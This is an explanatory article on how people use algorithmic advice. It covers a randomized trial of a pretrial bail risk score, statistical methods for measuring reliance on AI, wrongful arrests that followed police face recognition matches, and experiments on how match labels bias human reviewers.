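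The score hardly changed how often the judge imposed cash bail (25.2% of cases without the score and 25.6% with it), but it did change who had to pay. When the recommendation was cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the score and 52% with it. When the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the score and 11% with it.

### Selective labels

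To find out whether these changes were improvements, we need to know which decisions were mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues use four letters for each case:

- *A* is the recommendation: 1 for cash bail, 0 for a signature bond.
- *Z* is the provision of the score: 1 if the judge saw it, 0 if not.
- *D* is the judge's decision: 1 for cash bail, 0 for a signature bond.
- *Y* is the outcome: 1 if the arrestee misses a court date or commits a new crime, depending on which outcome is being studied, and 0 if not.

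*D*(1) is the decision the judge would make with the score, and *D*(0) is the decision without it. *Y*(0) is what the arrestee would do after a signature bond. A false positive is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond, and a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then gets into trouble.

Nobody can observe *Y*(0), the outcome without cash bail, for an arrestee who received it. If she stays out of trouble, that may be because of the bail or because she was never a risk. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes we can observe. We can count the judge's false negatives but not the false positives, the cases where bail was unnecessary.

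Random assignment lets researchers measure the change in false positives without counting the false positives themselves. Imai's slides give the number of arrestees who committed a new crime after each decision.

| Decision and outcome | Without the score | With the score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, new crime (false negative) | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime (correct) | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) | +0.7 points |
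| Cash bail (correct or needless) | 238 (25.2%) | 243 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

Because the groups are random, the share of people who would commit no new crime on a signature bond should be the same in both, apart from chance. Each of these people received either a signature bond, which was correct, or cash bail, which was needless. If the correct signature bonds rise by 0.7 points, needless bail must fall by 0.7 points. In symbols, let *p*₀₀ be the share of all cases with a correct signature bond and *p*₀₁ the share with needless bail. Then:

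*p*₀₁(with score) − *p*₀₁(without) = *p*₀₀(without) − *p*₀₀(with score)

(The journal version, which Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) published under the same title, prints the right-hand side with its sign reversed, but its main theorem has the correct sign.)

False negatives fell by 1.1 points and false positives by 0.7. Total errors fell by about 1.7 points, calculated from the unrounded figures. The rate of new crimes is 28% in the slides and 25% in the paper, so these figures illustrate the method and are not the paper's own estimate.

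### No significant gain in accuracy

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's total errors, false negatives or false positives. This was true for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and when they analyzed men, women, white and non-white arrestees separately.

This doesn't show that the score had no effect on accuracy. A simple 95% confidence interval from Imai's counts for new crimes runs from a 9-point fall in total errors to a 5.5-point rise. Ben-Michael and colleagues, who also adjust for the features of each case, call their estimates "relatively precise". But the score could only affect accuracy by changing decisions, and it raised the judge's agreement with the recommendation by only 5.6 points. If seeing a recommendation never led the judge to decide against it, accuracy could have improved by at most 5.6 points. A simple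 comparison with this many cases would fail to detect even that improvement about two times in three.

They also looked for cases in which the score would be worth showing. For new crimes, the best rule they found was to show it only when both six-level scores were fairly high and the flag for violence was raised. Compared with never showing the score, this would reduce total errors by about 1 percentage point.

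### If the score had decided alone

No hearing was decided by the score alone, but we know what each decision would have been if it had been. Where the judge agreed with the recommendation, relying on the score alone would have led to the same mistakes, so only the disagreements matter for comparing the two.

In the hearings without the score, the judge gave 195 people a signature bond when the recommendation was cash bail, and we know how they behaved. The judge also imposed cash bail on 89 people when the recommendation was a signature bond, and we don't know how they would have behaved without it. Each of the 89 could mean one more error for the score than for the judge, or one fewer, so the difference in errors could fall anywhere in a range of 178, or about 19 percentage points. In the hearings with the score, only 70 people got cash bail when the recommendation was a signature bond.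 Because the two groups are alike, combining them narrows the range to about 15 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues can therefore only put bounds on the difference in errors between the judge and the score alone.

The bounds can still settle some questions. If the score alone had determined bail, the 195 would have faced cash bail and the 89 would not. Even if all 89 would have stayed out of trouble, this would have spared only 89 people needless bail. So if more than 89 of the 195 stayed out of trouble, the score would have led to more needless bail than the judge's decisions did.

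Ben-Michael and colleagues found that using the score alone would have led to substantially more needless bail than the judge's decisions, whichever outcome they used. The difference was particularly large for non-white arrestees. Among white arrestees and among women, it was not statistically significant when the outcome was a missed court date or a new crime. False negatives generally did not differ significantly between the score and the judge.

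For violent crime, this result follows almost automatically from the base rate. The recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. Only about 5% of arrestees committed a new violent crime, so most of the additional cash bail recommendations were bound to be for people who wouldn't have committed one.

Whether the judge is better overall depends on how bad a needless bail is compared with the harm it is meant to prevent. The judge was preferable to the score alone if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, or at least 0.35 times as bad as a new violent crime. Below these values, the result was ambiguous. The score alone was never preferable, even when a missed court date or new crime counted a hundred times as much as a needless bail.

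The judge may do better partly because judges have information the score leaves out. Imai mentions the police officer's affidavit and what the defence lawyer says about the arrestee's family and job. Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the score's inputs to Llama 3, an open-weight language model, and asked it to decide. It too would have imposed much more needless bail than the judge. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so this is poor evidence about what a current model would do, although a current model given the same inputs would also lack the judge's extra information.

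### What the trial attributes to the score and to the judge

The judge did not impose measurably more needless bail with the score than without it. The trial therefore gives no evidence that providing the score caused this kind of harm, although following it mechanically probably would have. The judge saw 335 recommendations of cash bail and rejected 162 of them, so any errors among those 162 did not lead to needless bail.

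We can't determine from the trial how much needless bail the judge imposes without the score. Of the 238 people who received cash bail in the group without the score, anywhere from almost none to all might have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. We know roughly how much the score changed the total amount of needless bail, but not the total itself, so we can't calculate Shapley shares for the score and the judge. Those require the amount of harm under each combination of causes.

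Any effect of the score in this trial should be indirect, occurring only through the judge's decision. This assumes that learning of the score doesn't change how arrestees behave. In a Dane County hearing described by PBS Wisconsin, the court official setting bail announced in front of the arrestee a decision to "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". The remark is a problem for the method only if hearing that a score favoured his release changes an arrestee's behaviour, which is conceivable.

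The definition of a needless bail also ignores whether bail prevents crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct if the arrestee would have committed a new crime on a signature bond, even if the arrestee commits one on cash bail too. In Imai's counts, 110 of the 481 people who received cash bail committed a new crime anyway. If they would also have done so on a signature bond, all 110 bails count as correct. Imai, Jiang and colleagues had earlier separated such "risky" cases from "preventable" ones, in which the arrestee would commit a new crime only on a signature bond, but this requires stronger assumptions.

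### Habits that carry over from case to case

The comparison also assumes that showing the judge a score in one case does not affect decisions in later cases. Raji and Liu (2025) doubt this in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*. The trial had a single judge, who saw the score only in even-numbered cases. A judge who wants to treat everyone consistently might pay little attention to a score that is missing half the time, or might learn its patterns and apply them to the odd-numbered cases. Either habit would make the score look less influential than it would be if the judge always saw it.

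Raji and Liu model the judge's responsiveness, which is the probability of following a recommendation when the judge would otherwise have decided differently. In their "treatment exposure" model, responsiveness rises with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a score:

responsiveness = *b* + *a* × (share of earlier cases with a score)

A judge who sees the score half the time has a responsiveness of *b* + *a*/2, while one who always sees it has *b* + *a*. The trial would therefore underestimate the effect of always showing the score.

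In Dane County, the judge disagreed with the score nearly a fifth less often when shown it. In the extreme case where *b* is zero, responsiveness would be proportional to exposure. Showing the score every time would then double its influence, and the judge would depart from the recommendation in about 19% of cases instead of 24.5%.

The trial could instead overestimate the score's influence. In another of Raji and Liu's models, the judge has a limited capacity to act on high-risk warnings and pays less attention as they accumulate. Showing the score in every case would double the number of warnings, so each one would influence the judge less than in the trial.

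Ben-Michael and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by analysing only first arrests, and they cite a statistical test from the earlier analysis that found no significant carry-over. Raji and Liu reply that this test couldn't detect carry-over from a habit that depends on the share of cases with a score. The test reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps that share at one half. After enough cases, such a habit settles at a constant level, which reshuffling doesn't affect.

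Raji and Liu's objection shows that the trial could be misleading, but not that it is. They also ran simulations on the Dane County data, in which changing how often each simulated judge saw the score altered the score's estimated effect by up to ten times for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. But they had programmed the simulated judges to have the habits at issue.

The objection matters because the judge in the trial saw the score only half the time, and the county went on to show it routinely. In a memo titled *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), the county announced that from 3 January 2020 it would print the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody.

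Raji and Liu recommend randomising at two levels, first judges and then cases. For example, a trial could assign some judges to see the score in every case, some in half of their cases and some in none. Comparing the judges who always see the score with those who never do would measure the effect of the full policy. Some judges would see the score in only half of their cases, and comparing their other cases with those of judges who never see it would show whether habits formed with the score carry over to cases without it. The trial would need many judges, because with only one or two in each group, a difference between the groups might reflect the individual judges rather than the score.

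### Following advice too often and following the wrong advice

Even a perfectly designed trial of this kind would not show why a person with an AI adviser makes mistakes. She may follow the advice too often or too rarely, or about the right number of times but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate these two sources of loss in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

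They define reliance as how often a person adopts the AI's answer when it differs from her own. Suppose a student and an AI disagree on 100 exam questions, and each is right on 50 of them. The student would get 50 correct answers if she always followed the AI or never did, and all 100 if she followed it only when it was right. She follows the AI on 60 questions, where it is right 35 times, and keeps her own answer on the other 40, where she is right 25 times, so she gets 60 correct answers in total.

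| How the final answers are chosen | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Always or never following the AI | 50 |
| The student, who follows it 60 times | 60 |
| Following it 60 times, in the best possible cases | 90 |
| Following it in exactly the right cases | 100 |

Someone who had to follow the AI 60 times could choose the 50 questions on which it was right, but would also have to accept 10 wrong answers. So 10 of the student's 40 mistakes come from relying on the AI too much, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. The other 30 come from failing to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, which they call discrimination loss. They divide each loss by 50, the most that combining the two sources of answers could add here, to get a reliance loss of 20% and a discrimination loss of 60%.

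One of the experiments they reanalysed comes from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues. Participants answered four-option questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. One condition had no explanations of the AI's answers, and three had different kinds of explanations. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations did not significantly improve their results. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much.

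Guo and colleagues found that participants relied on the AI too much in all four conditions, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance was discrimination loss. If this is right, telling participants to trust the AI less would hardly have helped, because they needed a better way to recognise the questions it was likely to get wrong.

The size of the discrimination loss depends on how well an ideal decision-maker could have done. Guo and colleagues' main calculation overestimates this. Because almost every case in the data is unique, their ideal decision-maker in effect knows which answer turned out to be right. They repeated the calculation with similar cases grouped together, which gives a more cautious estimate, and discrimination loss was still the main problem.

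We can't divide the Dane County judge's errors in this way, because the method requires the judge's own decision in each case before seeing the score, and the trial didn't record one. Asking for it might also change the judge's behaviour. Guo and colleagues reanalysed another experiment, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. People who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss, but a slightly higher discrimination loss, than people who saw the AI's prediction from the start.

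## Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

The Dane County trial compared bail hearings with and without a risk score. Most of the public evidence on police face recognition comes instead from individual mistaken arrests. These cases show in detail how a computer error can lead to someone being jailed, but they provide very little evidence of how often this happens.

### How a face search produces a name

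When a phone checks its owner's face, it makes a one-to-one comparison. Police who have a picture of an unknown person usually need a one-to-many search, which compares that picture with every face in a database. It has four steps:

1. An officer submits a "probe image", often a still from a security camera.
2. The software finds the face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that describes its features.
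3. The software compares this template with the template of each stored face and calculates a similarity score.
4. It returns a candidate list, the faces with the highest scores, for a person to check.

The list of candidates returned by a face recognition search can contain dozens or hundreds of faces, and the correct match may be far down. At most one person on it can be the culprit, so nearly everyone on a long list is a false positive.

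The similarity score measures how close two templates are. Some systems express it as a percentage and others as a number up to 1,000. A score of 93% does not mean there is a 93% chance that the two pictures show the same person. That chance also depends on how many other people would score as highly, and on whether the culprit is in the database.

Suppose, for illustration, that one stranger in a million would score 93% or more against a particular probe image. The St. Louis police search a database of about 250,000 mugshots, while a Florida system called FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If we treat each image as a different person, the expected number of strangers scoring that high is about 0.25 in the St. Louis database and more than 38 in FACES.

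| | 250,000 faces | 38.5 million faces |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people expected to score 93% or more | 0.25 | 38.5 |
| Chance that at least one innocent person does | 22% | Almost 100% |
| Share of such scores that are right, if the culprit is in the database and also scores 93% or more | 80% | 2.5% |
| Share that are right, if the culprit is not in the database | 0% | 0% |

Someone in the database will have the highest similarity score even when the culprit isn't in it. An agency can set a minimum score for the software to return a match, but a close lookalike will still meet it. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit but is also likely to contain a closer lookalike.

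### Robert Dillon's arrest

In August 2024 police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The account below comes from his *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, and *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July, which contain allegations rather than findings.

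On 2 November 2023 a man in the restaurant repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next day an officer viewed the security footage and took two photographs with his phone. Dillon's lawyers believe that the officer photographed the computer screen, and that police later used these photographs, or others of similar quality, for the face search. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and at an angle to the camera.

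An export of the original video would have given the software a more detailed image, and Dillon might not have appeared on the list. But if the real culprit wasn't in the database, another lookalike would have taken Dillon's place and could have been wrongly arrested instead.

The investigator sent the pictures to nearby agencies. On 15 December a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email, and the investigator recorded in his notes a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe that the email didn't mention the picture's poor quality, the number of other candidates or their scores, or that the result was only a lead. If the sergeant had sent twenty names with scores between 88% and 93%, the investigator would have had an obvious reason for doubt. Whether he would have acted on it is less clear, because his department's written policy already described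 such results as "strictly investigative leads".

The investigator phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, except to pass the exit on the highway, and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. The scar might not have helped the investigator much, since a blurred picture could hide it. The restaurant manager had given more useful evidence in November, when she told the investigator that the suspect was a regular customer. Dillon lived 300 miles away, so he was very unlikely to be one.

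Following up this lead would probably have cleared Dillon within days. The suspect was a regular customer, so the restaurant might have had older and better footage of him. Dillon's lawyers also believe that the suspect ordered online, in which case the payment records could have identified him. They allege that the police never asked for the footage or the records.

In January an analyst searched licence plate records for Dillon's two vehicles and found no record of either in the county around the date of the crime. This is weaker evidence, because he could have travelled in another car or not passed a camera.

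On 10 January 2024 an officer showed the manager six photographs. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100%" sure. Without her identification, the case would have rested almost entirely on the face recognition score.

The case file then has no entries for more than six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. According to Dillon, the application left out his denial, the licence plate search, the distance to his home, the manager's remark about a regular customer and the quality of the picture. His lawyers argue that no reasonable judge who knew all this would have signed the warrant. They are advocates for him, but the omitted facts do seem to outweigh the evidence the application included.

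On 26 August a deputy from a third agency arrested Dillon at his house. When Dillon and his wife protested, the deputy said that it was "all Jacksonville". He had a signed warrant and no reason to know what was missing from it, so he could hardly have caught the error. Dillon spent a night in jail, pledged the title to his truck to get out, and could not work for about a month. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

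On this account the search was a but-for cause of the arrest. The investigator had already gone through booking photographs and the local sex offender registry without finding a suspect, and nothing else connected Dillon to the crime. The failure to follow up on the regular customer was very likely a but-for cause too, and so were the omissions from the application if the judge would have refused to sign a complete one. As in the benefits office, several parties can each be responsible for the whole harm under this test.

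Dillon's lawyers also claim that he would not have been arrested without the phrase "93% match". This is less certain, because the investigator might have pursued Dillon just as readily if he had been given only a name. The investigator compared Dillon's mugshot with the footage himself and, as Dillon remembers the call, said that he was "convinced".

### A lineup that repeats the match

The warrant application presented two pieces of evidence against Dillon, the face search and the manager's identification. It noted that she had chosen the same man the sergeant had identified with face recognition. The two identifications were not independent, so their agreement did not strengthen the case as much as agreement between independent sources would have.

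A face search finds people who look like the culprit. Police then put one candidate's photograph in a lineup with "fillers", pictures of people known to be innocent. They choose fillers who resemble the candidate, not the culprit, whom they haven't yet found. An innocent candidate is therefore likely to look more like the culprit than the fillers do. "Of course they're going to pick him," Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, told The Washington Post for *Arrested by AI* (2025). He said police may in effect trick the witness.

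Some invented numbers can illustrate how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose the suspect has a 50% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. If he is innocent and looks no more like the culprit than the five fillers do, a witness who always picks somebody will pick him one time in six. Being picked then raises the probability of his guilt from 50% to 83%. But if an innocent suspect is a lookalike whom witnesses would pick 60% of the time, being picked raises it only to 57%, and an investigator who doesn't allow for the resemblance will be far too confident.

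The manager had seen the suspect several times, which should have made her a better witness than a passer-by. She was nevertheless certain about the wrong man, which suggests a strong resemblance. The lineup also had problems, because more than two months had passed and the officer let her view all six photographs side by side. Viewing them together makes it easier to pick the closest likeness instead of checking each face against memory.

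The investigator's own comparison has the same weakness as the manager's. When he looked at the mugshot and the footage, he saw the resemblance that had put Dillon on the list. According to the Post's Online Journalism Awards entry for *Arrested by AI*, police often "confirmed" a match with only their own visual comparison or a photo lineup.

Sometimes police contaminate a lineup by prompting the witness. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail after a face recognition search in St. Louis put him in a lineup. The search used a blurry picture of a man with a hood and a surgical mask. The victim had a brain injury and told officers that he remembered very little. According to The Washington Post, he first leaned towards another man's photograph, and a detective kept prompting him until he chose Gatlin's. A judge later ruled that prosecutors could not use the identification.

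### Robert Williams, Angela Lipps and Alain Vizcay Osorio

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches. The face recognition software had returned hundreds of candidates (we don't know how many it returned in Dillon's case), and a trained examiner for the state of Michigan chose Williams from among them. She later testified that she "loved" his facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips. After she chose him, a photo lineup appeared to confirm her choice, and Williams spent about thirty hours in custody.

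It is difficult to say what the model got wrong, because it is designed to return hundreds of similar faces, almost all of them the wrong person, and a human examiner chose one. The examiner's skill is at least as relevant as the algorithm's accuracy, and experiments on examiners give reason for concern. Detroit paid Williams $300,000 in a 2024 settlement and agreed that officers would collect independent evidence before seeking a warrant.

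According to the *First Amended Complaint*, Angela Lipps, who lives in Tennessee, was wrongly arrested in July 2025 at the request of police in Fargo, North Dakota, after a face search. Like Dillon, she was far from where the crime happened. So was Randal Quran Reid, whom police in Georgia arrested on a warrant from Louisiana, a state he had never visited.

A witness or an informant usually names someone connected to the place or the victim. A face recognition search of millions of driver's licences and mugshots can produce a suspect with no connection to either. The lack of a connection is a warning sign that investigators can easily check for, and police have to establish a connection before they can give the match much weight.

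Alain Vizcay Osorio was charged after a man tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, in August 2024. Uniting Now (2026) reports in a newsletter article, *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, that the face recognition search returned an old booking photograph of Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and the Facebook profile of a different man. If so, it was clear from the result alone that at least one candidate was wrong. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

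On 6 November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit against the detective. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes his view that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also held that, at this stage, the detective does not have qualified immunity, a defence that often protects officials from lawsuits. The detective denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law.

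Meredith asked a counterfactual question similar to the one about Dillon's warrant, and found "good reason" to believe that Osorio's warrant would have been refused if the detective had fully explained how he settled on Osorio. The ruling lets the case continue but does not establish what happened. It also does not divide responsibility for the harm between the detective and the software, because Meredith was deciding whether Osorio could sue the detective.

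In another case, the software made no mistake. Miami police jailed Jason Vernau for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The Washington Post found that the search had correctly identified him as the man in the video, but the bank had sent police the wrong clip. That clip showed Vernau cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque on the same day. Checking the transaction time would have cleared him.

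### Arrests without independent evidence

The Post also identified 75 police departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests. The records of 17 were too vague to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Of the remaining 23 departments, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

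The 15 departments make up 65% of the 23 with detailed records. This is a share of departments, not arrests, and a single arrest that lacked evidence was enough to put a department among the 15. The 23 departments also weren't a random sample, because many others shared nothing or kept poor records. Departments that keep careful records might also check matches more carefully, in which case the true proportion would be higher, but the Post's figures can't confirm this.

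An arrest made without independent evidence can still be of the right person. The Post found four such arrests in Florence, where Osorio's case began. One person pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still pending when the article appeared. The local prosecutor, Louis Kelly, defended the practice, saying that officers must be allowed to use "common sense and available methods".

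### Bad policing or a tool that invites it

Many commentators blame the police. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn't with the biometrics*, a trade press article, argues that the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look like the suspect, and that the mistakes come afterwards. Fortune's *Police continue to use facial recognition software despite evidence of racial bias* (2025) likewise blames institutions rather than the companies that build the tools. Most of the people arrested could have been cleared with little work, which supports this view. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, for example, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody else.

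The police agencies mostly agree that a match alone is not enough for an arrest, but each says the decisive step belongs to someone else. Jacksonville Beach police said they submit all warrant requests to the State Attorney's Office, which alone decides whether to proceed. The Jacksonville sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, said he would probably "kick you out of my office" if an officer offered a face recognition hit as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates FACES, said results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to rely on one. In the Williams case, Michigan's state police said they rely on investigators to corroborate the leads they send out.

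Waters's own office does not seem to have followed his standard. According to Dillon's lawyers, Jalil Richardson was at work in North Carolina, 400 miles away, when somebody stole a car in Jacksonville. They allege that sheriff's officers called him an "85% match", showed the victim a photo lineup and did nothing else before his arrest. He spent nearly three months in jail. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a botched investigation by the same office that cost another innocent man $45,000.

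Civil liberties groups think that blaming individual officers understates the technology's role. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), a statement from the ACLU, which represents Dillon, calls the tools unreliable and says they are hurting people. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* argues that because the software is designed to find similar faces, its errors mislead witnesses and police. A precise-looking percentage can also encourage automation bias.

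The lookalike argument seems right, and it explains why police habits that worked well enough with other leads can fail with face recognition. A false tip from an anonymous caller usually names somebody who doesn't look much like the man in the video, so a glance at a photograph corrects it. A false result from a face search will often pass that check, and a lineup as well, because the person does look like him. An officer who checks both kinds of lead in the same way will make more mistakes with face searches without being any more careless, because the software's errors interact with the officer's method of checking.

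Phone location, payment records and other evidence of a suspect's whereabouts don't depend on his face, so they can expose a lookalike as well as they can expose a malicious tip. Telling officers to be sceptical is less useful. The Jacksonville Beach policy required them to make the agency's "own identity determination", and an officer could easily think that a lineup satisfied this requirement. Detroit and Indiana have a more precise rule, which prohibits arrests based only on a face recognition result followed by a photo lineup.

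Mistaken identifications were also common before face recognition. The Post cites a national register in which 986 exonerations since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, involved a mistaken witness. Police credit the software with solving difficult cases, and some of those arrests may have spared an innocent person from suspicion. To measure the software's overall effect on wrongful arrests, we would have to compare policing with and without it, and a collection of its failures can't provide that comparison.

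### The missing denominator

Nobody knows how many people police have wrongly arrested after a face search. The Post counted eight in January 2025, and the ACLU counted 15 in June 2026. News4JAX's *Fort Myers man sues Jax Beach police, JSO* (2026) attributes a count of more than two dozen to Dillon's attorneys, but their court filings give 15.

Published counts of these wrongful arrests are probably too low. The Washington Post obtained records of more than 1,000 investigations that used face recognition and found that many of the people arrested never learn of its role (*Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests*, 2024). Cases can also take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman, in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026.

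Even with a full count of wrongful arrests, we couldn't determine how much the software and the police each contributed. We would also need to know how many searches were run and how many of the software's errors officers caught.

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Searches that produce an innocent suspect | 5,000 | 10 |
| Innocent suspects whom officers rule out | 4,995 | 5 |
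| Wrongful arrests | 5 | 5 |

The Post found that police had not independently connected the suspect to the crime in any of the known wrongful arrests. This would be true however good the detectives were, because a wrong match that officers catch does not lead to an arrest. A city with terrible software and excellent detectives could have the same five wrongful arrests as a city with excellent software and detectives who miss half of its errors. In both cities, the detective would have failed to check properly in every case.

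The same selection bias affects the figures on lineups. According to Dillon's lawyers, a witness picked the lookalike in more than half of the 15 known cases. This doesn't show that witnesses pick lookalikes more than half the time, because when a witness rejects a lookalike, police often have no case and nobody hears about the false match.

The known cases are also weak evidence about the causes of racial disparities. Seven of the eight people in the Post's count are Black. Federal tests have found that some algorithms misidentify Black people more often, but police might also search for Black suspects more often, and Black people might be overrepresented in mugshot databases. Any of these could produce the pattern, and telling them apart requires records of every search.

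According to the original *Complaint*, FACES is used for more than 8,000 searches a month, or roughly 100,000 a year. Dividing the few known wrongful arrests in Florida by that annual total would give a tiny but largely meaningless rate, because we don't know how many searches led to an arrest or how many wrongful arrests remain hidden. It is also uncertain whether FACES produced Dillon's match. The original complaint named it as the system used, but the amended complaint does not and no longer lists the Pinellas sheriff as a defendant.

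An agency could collect the missing figures by recording every candidate list, what officers did about each candidate, and how the case ended. Dillon's lawyers believe that the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had no written policy requiring such audits of the results it sent to other agencies. Even a complete log would leave a version of the selective labels problem, because when officers reject a candidate and never solve the crime, nobody learns whether that candidate was the culprit.

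## Experiments on people who check face recognition results

Unlike police, researchers running an experiment know who is in every picture, so they can count both the errors a human check removes and the errors it adds. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a study of how well people recognise low-resolution faces, quotes police guidelines that call this check "arguably the most important" step in a face search.

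### Candidate lists at a passport office

*Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of people on candidate lists from a system that Australia used to detect passport fraud. Commercial software searched more than a million passport photographs for the eight faces most similar to an applicant's. On half of the lists, the researchers replaced the lowest-ranked face with an older photograph of the applicant. For adults, these photographs were almost ten years old on average. Participants had to find the applicant or say that none of the faces matched.

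Students judged 45% of the lists correctly when the applicant was an adult, and 39% when the applicant was a child. Both scores are better than guessing at random among the nine possible answers for each list. However, a student who answered "absent" every time would have caught no fraud and still scored 50%.

In a second experiment, participants had 18 seconds for each list. Untrained people were right 47.6% of the time, and passport officers who used the software at work were right 48.1% of the time. The officers averaged eight years of service, but those who had served longer did no better. Seven specialist facial examiners, who had more training and spent much of their day comparing faces, scored 69.1%.

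The examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else did, but they picked the wrong person less often, by about 25 percentage points on lists without the applicant. Picking the wrong person is the error that matters to an innocent person on a list. White and colleagues could not tell whether training had made the examiners better or whether they had become examiners because they were already good at the task.

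White and colleagues concluded that human operators could halve the accuracy measured in benchmarks. In a US government test, the same software had put the right person among the top eight in about 90% of searches. If the operator then makes the wrong decision on half of the lists, the whole system is right in only about 45% of searches. This calculation is rough because the benchmark figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, while the operators' 50% error rate also includes lists without the right person. With the examiners' score, the same calculation gives 62%.

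### What a "same person" label does

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) tested whether seeing the software's decision can also mislead a reviewer, which the passport experiment did not test. In the study, 376 volunteers looked at pairs of faces. Some saw no label. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", and believed that a computer or another human had made the decision. The labels were unrelated to whether the faces matched.

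When two faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person 19% of the time without a label, 25% with a "same" label and 17% with a "different" label. When the faces belonged to the same person, volunteers correctly said so 72% of the time with a "same" label and 66% with a "different" label. Overall accuracy hardly changed with the labels.

Howard and colleagues explain this with signal detection theory, which separates a person's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well the person can tell matching pairs from non-matching ones, and the criterion is how alike two faces must look before the person calls them a match. The labels moved the criterion by 0.22 standard units, so volunteers required more or less resemblance depending on the label. The labels had no clear effect on sensitivity.

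In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with a digital mask over one face in each pair. They also told some volunteers that the algorithm was right 65% or 95% of the time, although its labels were again right only half the time.

| Experiment | Wrong "same" judgements when told "different" | Wrong "same" judgements when told "same" | Shift in criterion |
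|---|---|---|---|
| Howard and colleagues, no masks | 17% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Barragan and colleagues, no masks | 16% | 21% | 0.21 |
| Masks | 13% | 33% | 0.45 |
| Masks, algorithm "95% accurate" | 21% | 32% | 0.25 |
| Masks, algorithm "65% accurate" | 24% | 29% | 0.16 |

Masks doubled the influence of the label and made people less accurate but no less confident. A blurred or shadowed picture might have the same effect, since it also gives the reviewer less information.

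Barragan and colleagues conclude that making reviewers aware of the algorithm's errors reduces the bias. The shift in the criterion shrank, but mostly because people made more mistakes when the label said "different". When it said "same", the dangerous case for an innocent suspect, the error rate fell only from 33% to 32% or 29%. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the experiment provides little evidence that such a warning would prevent false identifications.

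A wrong "same" label causes only some of the errors that reviewers make when they see it. In the first experiment, 19 of every 25 such errors would have happened without the label, assuming the label never prevents an error. The other six are the label's indirect effect, which occurs through a change in the reviewer's judgement. The estimate is imprecise because the margins of error around the two error rates, 19% without the label and 25% with it, overlap slightly.

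It is also debatable whether this is automation bias, which means giving a machine's output more weight than its reliability warrants. Any weight was too much because the labels were worthless, but the volunteers had no way of knowing they were. They also followed labels attributed to a person just as readily, although more of them said they distrusted identifications by other people than by a computer.

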